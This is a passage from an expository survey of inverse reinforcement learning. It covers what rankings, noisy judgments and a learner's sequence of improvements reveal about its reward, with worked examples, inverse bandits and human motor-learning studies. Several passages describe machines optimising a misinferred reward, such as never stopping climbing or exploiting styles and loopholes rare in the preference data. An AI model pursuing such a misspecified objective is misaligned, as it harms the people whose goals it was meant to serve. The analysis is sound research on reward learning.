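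A noiseless judge can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards through ties. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, where doing the first action twice is worth exactly as much as doing the second once. If the judge declares a tie, this fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale open. By contrast, in an environment where one move has a positive reward and everything afterwards has none, any positive number for that move gives the same order.

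A single ranking from a judge gives the order of the attempts but not the sizes of the gaps between them. This is true even if the judge is fallible, because estimating the probability of a mistake takes many judgments of the same pair. Large gaps are especially hard to measure directly. With β = 1, a judge makes a mistake about once in 22,000 judgments when two returns differ by 10, and about once in 163,000 when they differ by 12. An observer can instead add up smaller gaps, but only if the record contains attempts of intermediate quality.

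The same limit applies to language models trained on comparisons. One model may answer one prompt better than another model does and a second prompt worse, and choosing between the models requires knowing how much each difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only the order of answers can always select the most preferred of the available models.

The size of the differences between rewards also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can improve a language model much more slowly than one that gets most pairs wrong. This can happen when the accurate reward model gives almost the same reward to all the answers the language model currently tends to produce.

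### What repeated judgments could add

On the climbing path, repeated judgments could reveal the cost of effort. Suppose c is 0.2 and β is 1. The step onto position 3 is worth 0.4, so the judge prefers the third attempt to the second 59.9 percent of the time. The step onto position 2 is worth 0.6, so the judge prefers the second attempt to the first 64.6 percent of the time. An observer who knows only these percentages can write

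β(1 − 3c) = 0.4 and β(1 − 2c) = 0.6,

and solve for β = 1 and c = 0.2. The best place to stop is then 4 or 5, which the ranking alone could not show. The gardener's first three harvests are less helpful. Both gaps equal w₁ + w₂, so no number of judgments could separate the two weights.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed pattern of the judge's mistakes. If the judge is twice as consistent about the later pair, perhaps because of practice, the third attempt wins 69 percent of the time instead of 59.9 percent. An observer who still assumes a single β would solve β(1 − 3c) = 0.8 and β(1 − 2c) = 0.6 and get c = −1. Unless the observer has ruled out negative costs in advance, the learner will appear to enjoy effort, and a machine given this goal would never stop climbing.

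Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend on the exact form of the noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate raise a similar concern about models of how people act on their goals. Most of these models assume some form of noisy optimality, but people discount the future and respond to risk in ways these models leave out. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

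### Steps that no attempt contains

All the theorems in the table assume that the judge can compare every attempt of the given kind that the environment allows. The only rewards left free are for impossible or unreachable steps, which cannot affect what any policy earns in that environment. A learner's record contains far fewer attempts. The step from 3 to 4 is possible for a fitter walker, but no recorded attempt contains it. Unlimited noisy comparisons among pieces of the recorded attempts would therefore determine the rewards for the first three steps but leave the fourth completely free, as if that step were impossible.

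The calculation that recovered c = 0.2 put the best stopping place at 4 or 5 only by assuming that every unit of effort carries the same penalty, however tired the walker becomes. If the penalty per unit jumped after position 3, the judgments about the first three attempts would not change.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a related result for a learner who chooses actions with Bradley-Terry-style noise. Their bound on the error in the inferred reward depends on how often the learner visited each state.

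A machine more capable than the learner can reach states that the learner could not. Skalse and colleagues observe that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states differ greatly between the environment where a machine learns the reward and the one where it uses it. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning system's inductive bias.

Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way can rank them differently if the odds of what happens in a state change, even a familiar one. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y average 1, but so do rewards of 101 and −99. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the only changes that leave the order of all policies intact while the odds stay the same are shaping, scaling and this kind of redistribution.

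If the probability of X rises to 60 percent, rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1, while rewards of 101 and −99 now average 21. Theorem 4.2 in Skalse and colleagues' paper shows that suitable rewards can give the new average any value, separately for each action whose odds have changed. The result covers evidence that depends only on average rewards, such as the policies observed in most inverse reinforcement learning. It would not apply to a judge who compares individual attempts and sees whether X or Y happened, as long as the record includes both outcomes.

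### A perfect fit and a bad choice

The gardener's example shows how badly a well-fitting reward function can turn out. Suppose the true weights are (1, 3) and the observer settles on (3, 1).

| Harvest | True return | Return the observer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| A = (5, 2) | 11 | 17 |
| B = (2, 5) | 17 | 11 |
| C = (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

The observer predicts the return of all three recorded harvests correctly, so its training error is zero, and even unlimited noisy judgments of those harvests would not reveal a mistake. A machine with the observer's weights aims for A, which is worse than what the gardener has already achieved. Its *regret*, the true return lost by not choosing the best possible option, is 6, the difference between the true returns of B and A.

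Usually a record is not completely silent about the behaviour that matters, but it may contain very little of it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a limit on the loss for a cautious version of preference tuning. Roughly, the loss is at most

√(C × average squared error on the data),

where C grows as the best policy's answers become rarer in the data. Suppose the best answer makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded answers, the learned reward is wrong by 1 for that answer, and it is exactly right for all the others. The average squared error is only 0.0001. But C is 10,000, so the theorem allows a loss of 1, as large as the error itself.

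According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, optimisation makes this worse because the trained policy may come to use styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons.

A fitting procedure can also go wrong even when the right reward function is among its options and agrees with every comparison. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three actions, where only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more take the first action, say, 5 percent of the time and the second action otherwise. The judge correctly prefers each of the other three demonstrators to the one who always takes the third action.

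When rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, minimising T-REX's loss assigns all the reward to the second action. This wrong reward gives the three recorded preferences a combined probability of 0.26, compared with 0.19 under the true reward. It makes two of the preferences much more probable but gives the third a probability of 0.5. A machine that optimises the wrong reward never takes the only valuable action.

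The example depends on which comparisons the judge left out. If the judge had also ranked the demonstrator who always takes the first action above the two who mostly take the second, the same procedure would have given the entire reward to the first action. The example also depends on the limit on reward size, which forces the procedure to fit some comparisons at the expense of others. It shows that a ranking with gaps near the top can mislead T-REX completely, but not that T-REX usually fails.

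### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues suggest that, instead of ranking demonstrators, the observer declare a maximum shortfall for each one, meaning how far its return could fall below the best possible return. A reward function stays in the *feasible set* only if, under that function, no demonstrator exceeds its declared shortfall. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it.

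The climbing path shows why a shortfall is informative. The ranking left c anywhere from 0 up to 1/3. Suppose the observer also knows that the third attempt is at most 0.6 short of the best return possible. If c were 0.1, going on to position 9 or 10 would add 2.1, which is more than 0.6. The largest possible gain is 0.6 when c is 0.16 and smaller when c is higher, so c must be at least 0.16. Position 10 is better than position 3 only if c is below 1/7, or about 0.143, so the observer now knows that moving from position 3 to position 10 would not be an improvement.

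Kim and colleagues give a simple condition that guarantees a new demonstrator will shrink the set. Suppose earlier demonstrators used n different combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends a share α of its time on combinations none of them used. The set shrinks if the newcomer's declared shortfall is below α/n. The proof uses a reward function that gives 1/n to each familiar combination and nothing to any other. This function makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it was already in the set, but it puts the newcomer α/n short of the best. With 50 familiar combinations and a newcomer who spends a fifth of the time on new ones, the declared shortfall must be below 0.004. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards for all combinations add up to 1 and each one is small.

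A learner can recover the right rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. For this to happen, each reward function that would make the ideal policy look poor must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's declared shortfall. The declared shortfall must be close to the actual one, since a much larger figure would rule out almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one experiment each demonstrator knew about a single portal, so adding demonstrators widened the coverage without improving anyone's skill. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, with zero being ideal. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all twenty. With a standard statistical method that fits a single reward function to the pooled behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to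 0.550. When later demonstrators knew more portals, and the twentieth knew them all, the shortfall fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the statistical one.

Another experiment tested a version for language models on arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The learned model preferred the best response to a slightly flawed one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The statistical method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing. Wider coverage brought a modest improvement here, and the tasks are much simpler than most of what people ask language models to do.

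In both experiments, the demonstrators' skills covered different parts of the task, and together they covered all of it. A single learner's attempts often lack this variety. The method also requires an estimate of how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. If the estimate is too low, it can exclude the true reward function. When the shortfall is unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually while checking performance on validation data. When a learner's best attempt is also the best anyone has seen, the right estimate depends on how much better an attempt could be, and the ranking contains no evidence about that.

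## What can be learned from how the learner improves

A ranking shows that the third attempt was better than the second, but not how the learner got from one to the other. Two walkers on the climbing path might both improve three times in a row, one adding the same distance each time and the other adding less and less. Their rankings are identical, yet the second walker seems to be approaching a place to stop. To infer anything from that slowdown, the observer needs a model of the *learning rule*, the procedure by which the learner changes its behaviour between attempts. How much the observer can infer depends on what they can safely assume about this rule.

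### Two successive policies

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a story about two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice learns a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob, who does not speak their language, watches her improve. The question is whether Bob could work out the rules from her progress and then outplay them both.

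Jacq and colleagues assume that Alice improves steadily, so that each of her policies has a higher expected return than the one before. This assumption alone gives Bob only a ranking of her policies, which places one constraint on the reward for each improvement. Bob can infer more about the reward because they also assume a particular learning rule, *soft policy improvement*.

A learner who follows this rule first estimates Q(s, a), the long-run return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the old policy. This return includes a bonus for keeping choices varied. The learner then adopts a new policy π₂ that chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ controls how random the choices are. Taking logarithms gives

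τ · ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − (a number that depends only on s).

The probabilities in the new policy therefore reveal how much better the learner thought one action was than another. To get from long-run returns to rewards, the observer subtracts what the learner expected to earn after the action. The result is

r(s, a) = τ · [ln π₂(a|s) + γ · (average difference between π₁ and π₂ in the next state)],

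where π₁ is the old policy, γ is the discount factor, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This reward function matches the true one up to potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. If the attempt ends after one action, only the logarithm matters, and the observer can work out differences in reward just as they would from a fallible judge's comparisons.

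One improvement is enough if the observer knows both policies exactly and knows how actions lead to new states. On a small grid, Jacq and colleagues started with a learner that moved at random and scored −19.7, then scored 0.72 after one improvement. An observer that saw only these two policies recovered a reward function that led to a score of 5.68, the best possible.

In practice, an observer sees attempts and has to estimate the policies behind them. Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 recorded actions from each policy and tried learners that followed other rules. The observer still did better than a learner using soft value iteration (4.73 to 3.59), but slightly worse than one using Q-learning (3.65 to 3.99). They also tested four simulated robots, on a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on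 three and −0.99 on the one-legged hopper. The hopper often fell over early in training, and they suspect the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was part of the learner's goal.

### Working backwards from a gradient step

Many learning algorithms make small adjustments to a policy instead of re-estimating all of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) introduces a method called LOGEL for such learners. The learner's policy depends on adjustable numbers θ, its *parameters*, and the learner changes them in the direction that raises its expected return fastest.

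The expected feature counts depend on the parameters. A table called the *Jacobian*, written G here, contains the rate at which each feature count changes with each parameter. Since the return is w·Φ, the direction of fastest improvement is G·w. If the learner takes a step of size η, its *learning rate*, in that direction, then

change in θ = η · G · w.

The observer can estimate the change and the Jacobian from the attempts, so only w is unknown. With several steps and some measurement error, no weights will fit every step exactly. LOGEL chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared misfits,

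Σ ‖Δₜ − ηₜGₜw‖²,

where Δₜ is the change in the parameters at step t. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ · Σ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ.

The climbing path shows what this adds to a ranking. Suppose the learner adjusts a single number x, the place to stop, and can stop between whole positions. Stopping at x takes x units of distance and x(x + 1)/2 units of effort, which agrees with the earlier totals of 1, 3 and 6. Moving x a little further adds distance at a rate of 1 and effort at a rate of x + 1/2. With a learning rate of 1, the learner stops at 1, then 1.7, then 2.26. The two changes give

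w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.7 and w₁ + 2.2w₂ = 0.56,

so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.2. Going further stops paying when 1 − 0.2(x + 1/2) reaches zero, which happens at 4.5, about twice as far as the learner has got. The ranking of the same three attempts would show only that c, the cost of a unit of effort, is below about 0.40.

This inference assumes that the learning rate stayed the same. If the rate fell from 0.7 to 0.56, the same three attempts fit a learner who doesn't mind effort and wants to walk for ever, but changes its habits more and more slowly. When the rates are unknown, LOGEL alternates between estimating the rates and estimating the weights until both stop changing. That can work when the policy has several parameters, because the direction of each change is informative even if its size is not. With only one parameter, the direction shows only that walking further was better, which the observer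 already knew from the ranking.

The formula also requires the matrix in its first bracket to be invertible, or *full rank*. It is not invertible if some change to the weights would have left every observed step the same. Ramponi and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the weighted sum of the Jacobians be full rank, but steps that cancel in that sum can still provide information about the weights. If the gardener adjusts only how much to water, and watering always adds equal amounts of tomatoes and mint, the observer cannot work out the two weights separately, just as with the first three harvests.

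When the matrix is close to failing the condition, small measurement errors produce larger errors in the weights. Suppose one adjustment adds tomatoes and mint in the ratio 1 to 1 and another adds them in the ratio 1 to 1.1. An error of 0.01 in measuring the second change then becomes an error of 0.1 in each weight. In the general bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove, the error is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is a lower limit on the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue measures how well the steps determine the combination of weights that is hardest to infer. Part of the bound comes from errors in the estimated Jacobians, and it shrinks only if the observer sees more attempts from each policy, not more learning steps.

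In their grid experiments, this second part did not seem to matter. LOGEL recovered the weights of five regions from a single learning step when it had good estimates of the Jacobian, and from several steps when the estimates were noisy. It also recovered the weights of learners that did not follow gradients, including a Q-learner. On the hopper, it found a good reward function where the method of Jacq and colleagues failed. But Ramponi and colleagues described the hopper's reward with only two features, the distance moved and the size of the actions. LOGEL therefore had to weight two relevant quantities, while the other method used a neural network that had to learn which quantities were relevant.

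Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They still assume a gradient learner, and its learning rate must be known and small. A single attempt provides too little data to estimate a policy, so they group successive attempts into bundles and treat each bundle as if one policy produced it. A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Their guarantee is weak for patient learners. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy that shifts by a tenth of a percent per attempt, a bundle of ten gives an error bound above 3.5 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

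A learner's goal may also change during learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method for estimating the reward of gradient learners when that reward occasionally jumps. The observer updates its estimate with a constant step size, so old evidence does not outweigh new evidence and the estimate can follow the change.

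### When the observer sees only choices

The gains are easiest to measure in a simpler problem. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. The learner sees what each choice pays and gradually settles on the best machine. In the *inverse bandit* problem of Guo and colleagues, an observer sees the choices but not the payoffs, and tries to estimate every machine's average payoff. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change the learner's behaviour, so Guo and colleagues tell the observer the best machine's average payoff, but not which machine it is.

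The learner's choices before it settles are the most informative, because a sensible learner gives up quickly on a terrible machine and slowly on one almost as good as the best.

There is a limit to how well any observer can do. Let n be the number of times the learner tries a particular machine other than the best, and E[n] its expected value. Guo and colleagues prove that for every such problem, with average payoffs between 1/4 and 3/4, there is a second problem such that the observer's expected error about this machine in at least one of the two is no less than

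(1/16) · min(1/√E[n], 1).

With 100 tries the limit is about 0.006, and with one try or fewer it is about 0.06. The limit applies even if the observer knows the learning rule, because someone who had seen every payoff would face the same limit. An efficient learner tries a bad machine only about log T times in T choices, so extending the record from a thousand choices to a million doubles the number of tries and lowers the limit by just 29 percent. A learner who tries bad machines more often is easier to learn from, as Guo and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

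Many tries do not guarantee a good estimate, however. A learner might choose machines at random for a fixed period, perhaps about the first 10,000 of a million choices, and then stick with the one that paid best. This rule, called *explore-then-commit*, is reasonable because the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. But the length of the random period does not depend on the payoffs, so the observer would see the same pattern whether the losing machine was slightly worse or far worse.

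Guo and colleagues also considered an estimate based only on how often the learner tried each machine. Efficient learners try bad machines less often, so the counts rank the machines correctly. But they don't give accurate payoffs, because the exact relation between count and payoff varies from machine to machine. This error does not shrink as the record gets longer.

The positive results are for learners whose rule the observer knows. Under *successive elimination*, the learner tries all the remaining machines in turn and keeps a margin of error C around each average. It drops a machine when its average falls more than 2C below the best. The moment of dropping therefore shows that the gap in payoff is close to 2C. In the standard version

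C = √(2 ln T / n),

so if T is 10,000 and the learner drops a machine after 200 tries, the gap is about 0.61. If the learner waits until 800 tries, the gap is about 0.30. A similar calculation works for the *upper confidence bound* rule, under which the learner always chooses the machine whose average plus margin is highest. In both cases the error is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical limit. An observer who knows the rule but not the constant in the margin can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, and so could say that one machine falls twice as far short of the best as another.

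The approach has practical uses when the learner is a computer. Guo and colleagues applied it to automated battery-charging experiments, in which an algorithm had searched 20 charging procedures for the one that gave the longest battery life. Using partly simulated data, they estimated the battery life under each procedure from the order of the algorithm's choices. The estimates improved as the record of choices grew.

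### A learner known only to do well in the end

An observer rarely knows a person's learning rule, but can make the much weaker assumption that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn under this assumption, and under the stronger one that the learner approaches Boltzmann-rational choice. A Boltzmann-rational learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), and its estimates converge to the true rewards. Their answers are the same whether a single situation repeats or the learner moves between states.

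| What the observer wants to recover | Learner with no regret | Learner approaching Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| An action about as good as the best one | Possible | Conjectured to be possible |
| The probabilities of noisy choice under the true reward | Impossible | Conjectured to be possible |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible, once the learner has tried every action |

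The observer can find the best action simply by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last time, and then loses at most slightly more than the learner does. But the observer cannot recover the rewards. Suppose the learner chooses the first action every time. It has no regret if only the first action has any value, and also none if all the actions are equally good, so no record of its choices can distinguish the two cases.

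A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more about its reward, for the same reason that a fallible judge does. If β is 1 and the learner chooses three actions 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, the first is worth about 0.7 (ln 2) more than the second and about 1.8 (ln 6) more than the third. The rewards of rare actions are hard to infer this way, because mistaking a frequency of 1 percent for 2 percent shifts the inferred reward by about 0.7, as much as mistaking 30 percent for 60. Accordingly, the error bound in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem grows as the least common action gets rarer.

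The theorem about rewards already gives some guarantee about the best action in the single-situation case, so the two conjectures leave a smaller gap than it appears from the table. If no inferred reward is wrong by more than e, choosing the action that looks best loses at most 2e. The conjectured bounds would be stronger because they do not depend on how rare the least common action is.

An observer who only wants to make good choices may be better off ignoring the early record. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study a learner whose options change from round to round, as when a doctor sees different patients. Their observer discards an initial stretch of choices and imitates the rest. The observer's expected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of rounds N grows, which is about as fast as the loss of a learner who sees the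 rewards. Kong and colleagues do not try to recover the exact reward parameters, because many parameters lead to the same choices.

The proof by Kong and colleagues assumes that after the discarded stretch, the learner's chance of a mistake has an upper limit below one half. Suppose the observer's rule disagrees with the learner 4 percentage points more often than the ideal rule does. If the learner errs at most 10 percent of the time, the observer's rule errs at most 5 percent of the time. If the learner errs up to 40 percent of the time, the observer's rule could err up to 20 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues argue that any standard no-regret learner meets their assumption. Strictly, though, having no regret limits only the average number of mistakes, so a learner could still be unreliable in rare situations.

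Kong and colleagues discard the exploratory choices that Guo and colleagues use to infer the payoffs. Late choices are the best evidence of what the learner prefers among familiar options, but early choices are the best evidence of how much worse the rejected options were. That difference matters when a machine has to compare those options with a new one.

### What the learner believes

While the learner is still exploring, its choices depend on its beliefs about the payoffs, which may be wrong. Someone who loses twice on the best slot machine may avoid it for a while. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true payoffs.

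They consider learners that choose at random, but favour options that seem likely to be best. In their model, the probability of choosing option a is

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ) / σₐ),

where μₐ is the payoff the learner expects, σₐ is its uncertainty, v is a known rising curve, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Running the formula backwards gives μₐ = κ + σₐ · v⁻¹(qₐ), and κ disappears when the observer subtracts one option from another. The uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried each option, so the observer can calculate it if they know how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much the payoffs vary. With two options, an uncertainty of 0.5 about each and the normal distribution's curve for v, a learner who chooses 60 to 40 believes that its favourite pays about 0.25 more.

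The calculation becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. On the normal curve, misjudging a probability of 40 percent by one percentage point changes v⁻¹(q) by about 0.03. Misjudging a probability of 2 percent by the same amount can change it by 0.27. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner chose something other than its eventual favourite, and in which both that option and the favourite had at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds, which they call the trade-off between stability and coverage.

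Their main measure of error averages over all rounds and counts the excluded rounds as zero. In a simulation with four options and 2,000 choices, this error kept falling, but the error on the rounds they used levelled off. The fall therefore came mostly from the learner choosing its favourite option more often, not from better estimates of its beliefs.

The observer also has to know the choice probabilities, which a single choice does not reveal. The observer can estimate them by counting how often the learner picks each option, if the learner makes many choices before updating its beliefs. With four options and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence that every observed frequency is within 6.4 percentage points of the true probability. Software can work in such batches, but a person is unlikely to make a thousand choices without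 learning anything in between.

### Where the results agree

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that payoffs cannot be recovered from a learner known only to have no regret. Their proof covers every such learner, including one that happens to start with the best action and never tries another. Guo and colleagues can recover payoffs because they assume the learner follows one of two known rules, neither of which would behave like that. A learner using upper confidence bounds, for example, tries every option at least once. Explore-then-commit also has no regret, so if the learner is assumed only to have no regret, both papers conclude that its payoffs cannot be recovered.

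Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice excludes the troublesome case in a different way. If all the actions were equally good, the learner would end up choosing them equally often, so a long record of only the first action would be strong evidence that this action was better. The record is the same under each assumption, but the observer can consider a different set of explanations for it.

This makes the choice of assumption risky when the learner is a person. Guo and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the rule is known in automated experiments, but they leave randomised rules, which people are known to use, for later work. Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles gradient steps, but note that it can also go backwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate every reward correctly, which is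 a lot to expect of someone with limited reasoning ability. The walker with a falling learning rate shows that an observer who assumes the wrong rule can fit every attempt exactly and still infer the wrong goal.

### Options the learner never tried

Even knowing the learning rule perfectly doesn't help to infer the payoff of an option the learner never tried, if that payoff is unrelated to the others. Guo and colleagues' lower limit stays at 1/16 for such an option however long the record is, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option.

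Shared features can let an observer estimate the payoffs of options that nobody has tried. Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, assume that each option's payoff is a weighted sum of its known features. If a film that is all comedy is worth 0.6 to a viewer and a film that is all drama is worth 0.2, an equal mix should be worth 0.4, even if nobody has watched it. The observer knows the learning rule, a version of successive elimination, and which options remain in each phase. It picks a few options that the learner dropped late, estimates their payoffs from when they were dropped, and solves for the weights.

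This works only if the set of options includes suitable ones that are close to the best option and differ from it in enough directions. How quickly the observer's error shrinks depends on the shape of the set. For some sets, the observer needs 16 times as many choices to halve the error, and for the most favourable ones about four times as many. Guha and colleagues tested the method on film ratings. They estimated a user's tastes from the films a recommendation algorithm had chosen, and suggest that the estimate could be used to predict how the user would like films the algorithm had never shown.

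Shared features also let the observer predict that the walker should stop at 4.5, provided that effort matters just as much further up. The observer can apply what they know about distance and effort to new places, but they cannot learn the weight of a feature that never varied in the record. For example, if none of the films the viewer tried had subtitles, their choices would be the same whether they loved or hated subtitles.

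## Skills learned first are not always the ones that matter most

A beginner at tennis might learn to serve fast within months but take years to serve accurately. Someone who watched only the early lessons could conclude that the beginner cared mostly about speed, when accuracy mattered just as much and was harder to improve. How quickly a skill improves depends on how easy it is to learn as well as how much the learner values it.

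### Easy skills and valued skills

The gradient learner shows how large this mistake can be. In the model of Ramponi and colleagues, such a learner changes its parameters by η·G·w, the learning rate times the Jacobian times the weights. Someone watching a tennis player sees the features improve, not the parameters. For a small step, the change in the feature counts is the change in the parameters multiplied by the rates in the Jacobian again:

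change in Φ ≈ Gᵀ · (η·G·w) = η · K · w, where K = GᵀG.

This derivation is an illustration built on their model, and it applies only to learners that follow the gradient. K describes what the learner finds easy, not what it wants. Its diagonal entries measure how easily each feature changes, and its off-diagonal entries measure how features change together.

Suppose the player values a unit of speed as much as a unit of accuracy, so w = (1, 1), and K has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then K·w = (10, 1), and speed improves ten times as fast as accuracy. An observer who infers priorities from these rates will assign weights of 10 and 1. That observer would recommend a technique that adds 1 unit of speed and reduces accuracy by 5 units, because its value under the inferred weights is 10 − 5 = 5, but its value to the player is 1 − 5 = −4.

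A roughly threefold difference in ease is enough to produce this result. The learner makes larger adjustments where they bring more improvement, and each unit of adjustment also has a larger effect there, so the difference in ease is squared. If a unit of adjustment adds 3.2 units of speed or 1 unit of accuracy, the entries of K are about 10 and 1.

An observer who knows K can undo the error by dividing each rate by the matching entry in K. This gives 10/10 and 1/1, the player's true weights.

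### Improvement in something worthless

Faster serves are also louder. Suppose the player cares only about speed, the second feature is now noise, and

K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

With w = (1, 0), the player places no value on noise, but K·w = (1, 0.8), so noise increases almost as fast as speed. An observer who took these rates as weights would prefer a racket that added a unit of noise and reduced speed by half a unit. Noise could increase even if the player disliked it. With weights of 1 for speed and −0.5 for noise, speed increases at a rate of 0.6 and noise at 0.3.

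A ranking of the attempts would not expose the mistake. If K stays the same, every step changes the features in the direction K·w, so an observer who uses K·w as the weights will rank each attempt above the one before, as the judge did.

To correct for features that move together, the observer has to multiply the observed changes by the inverse of K. For this K, that means subtracting 0.8 times the other feature's change from each feature's change, then dividing by 0.36. The result is (1 − 0.64)/0.36 = 1 for speed and (0.8 − 0.8)/0.36 = 0 for noise, which are the correct values.

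The correction needs accurate measurements. K has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for changes in which speed and noise rise together, and 0.2 for changes in which one rises as the other falls. Inverting K divides by these eigenvalues, so measurement errors that raise one and lower the other are multiplied by five. If the observer measures the changes as 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 0.8, the inferred weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and noise would appear to matter a third as much as speed. If the entries of 0.8 in K were 0.98, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0.02, and errors of the same size would give weights of −1.5 and 2.5, wrongly suggesting that the player wants slow, loud serves.

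When the matrix is nearly singular, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty prevents extreme estimates but introduces its own error. In the original example, a penalty of strength 0.2 gives weights of 0.7 and 0.2 even when the measurements are perfect.

### Accuracy before economy

Studies of how people learn movements show skills improving at different times. Huang, Kram and Ahmed (2012), in *Reduction of Metabolic Cost during Motor Learning of Arm Reaching Dynamics*, asked 15 people to move the handle of a robotic arm between two targets 20 cm apart. The robot pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to its speed. Each person made 500 reaches against this force, with a short rest halfway. The researchers measured how far each reach strayed from a straight line and calculated from the participants' breathing how much power they used above their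 resting level.

| | Start | After 250 reaches | After 500 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (cm) | 8.78 | 1.71 | 1.36 |
| Net metabolic power (watts per kg of body mass) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

About 95 percent of the fall in error came in the first half of practice, compared with about 36 percent of the fall in power. The early fall in power was too small to be statistically significant, but the later fall occurred in 13 of the 15 people.

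In the first half, error fell by 81 percent and power by 8 percent. An observer who compared these rates would conclude that people cared ten times as much about straight reaches as about saving energy. In the second half, error fell by 20 percent and power by 14 percent, which would suggest a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Nobody had told the participants to move in a straight line. They had to reach the target within a set time, so straighter movements may have been partly a by-product of meeting that requirement.

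The order of improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues took the starting error from the first reach, but they took the starting power from roughly the second to the fourth minute because breathing measurements lag. Participants had made about 60 reaches by the second minute, so the study could have missed an early fall in energy use. Although measured energy use improved late, muscle activity, another measure of effort, improved early. Among the seven people whose muscles the researchers monitored, activity in several arm muscles fell during the first half and then showed no detectable change.

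A later study of walking found a clearer separation. In *The dual timescales of gait adaptation*, Brinkerhoff, Sánchez and colleagues (2024) had 17 young adults walk for 20 minutes on a treadmill with one belt moving three times as fast as the other. Sideways stability adapted with time constants (the time taken for about 63 percent of the change) of 40 and 51 seconds for the two legs. The slow part of the fall in energy use had a time constant of 353 seconds. The mechanical work done by the legs, which force sensors recorded without the delay of breath measurements, took about as long to adapt.

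These figures imply that after one minute, roughly 70 to 78 percent of the change in stability would have happened, but only 16 percent of the slow fall in energy use. An observer who stopped watching then might conclude that walkers aim for stability and care little about effort. But Brinkerhoff and colleagues warn that they cannot fully separate stability from energy use, because stability affects how much energy walking takes. They also found no relationship between energy use and how uneven people's steps were, although mechanical work did predict this unevenness.

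Other results on the timing differ. The 2025 review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* reports that earlier research on treadmills of this kind found that energy use fell as people's steps became more even. *Forward and backward walking share the same motor modules* cites more recent studies that found no direct relationship in time between the two changes.

Error may fall first simply because there is more of it to remove. *Computational neurorehabilitation* describes a model in which people adapt their movements by minimising

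αe² + βu²,

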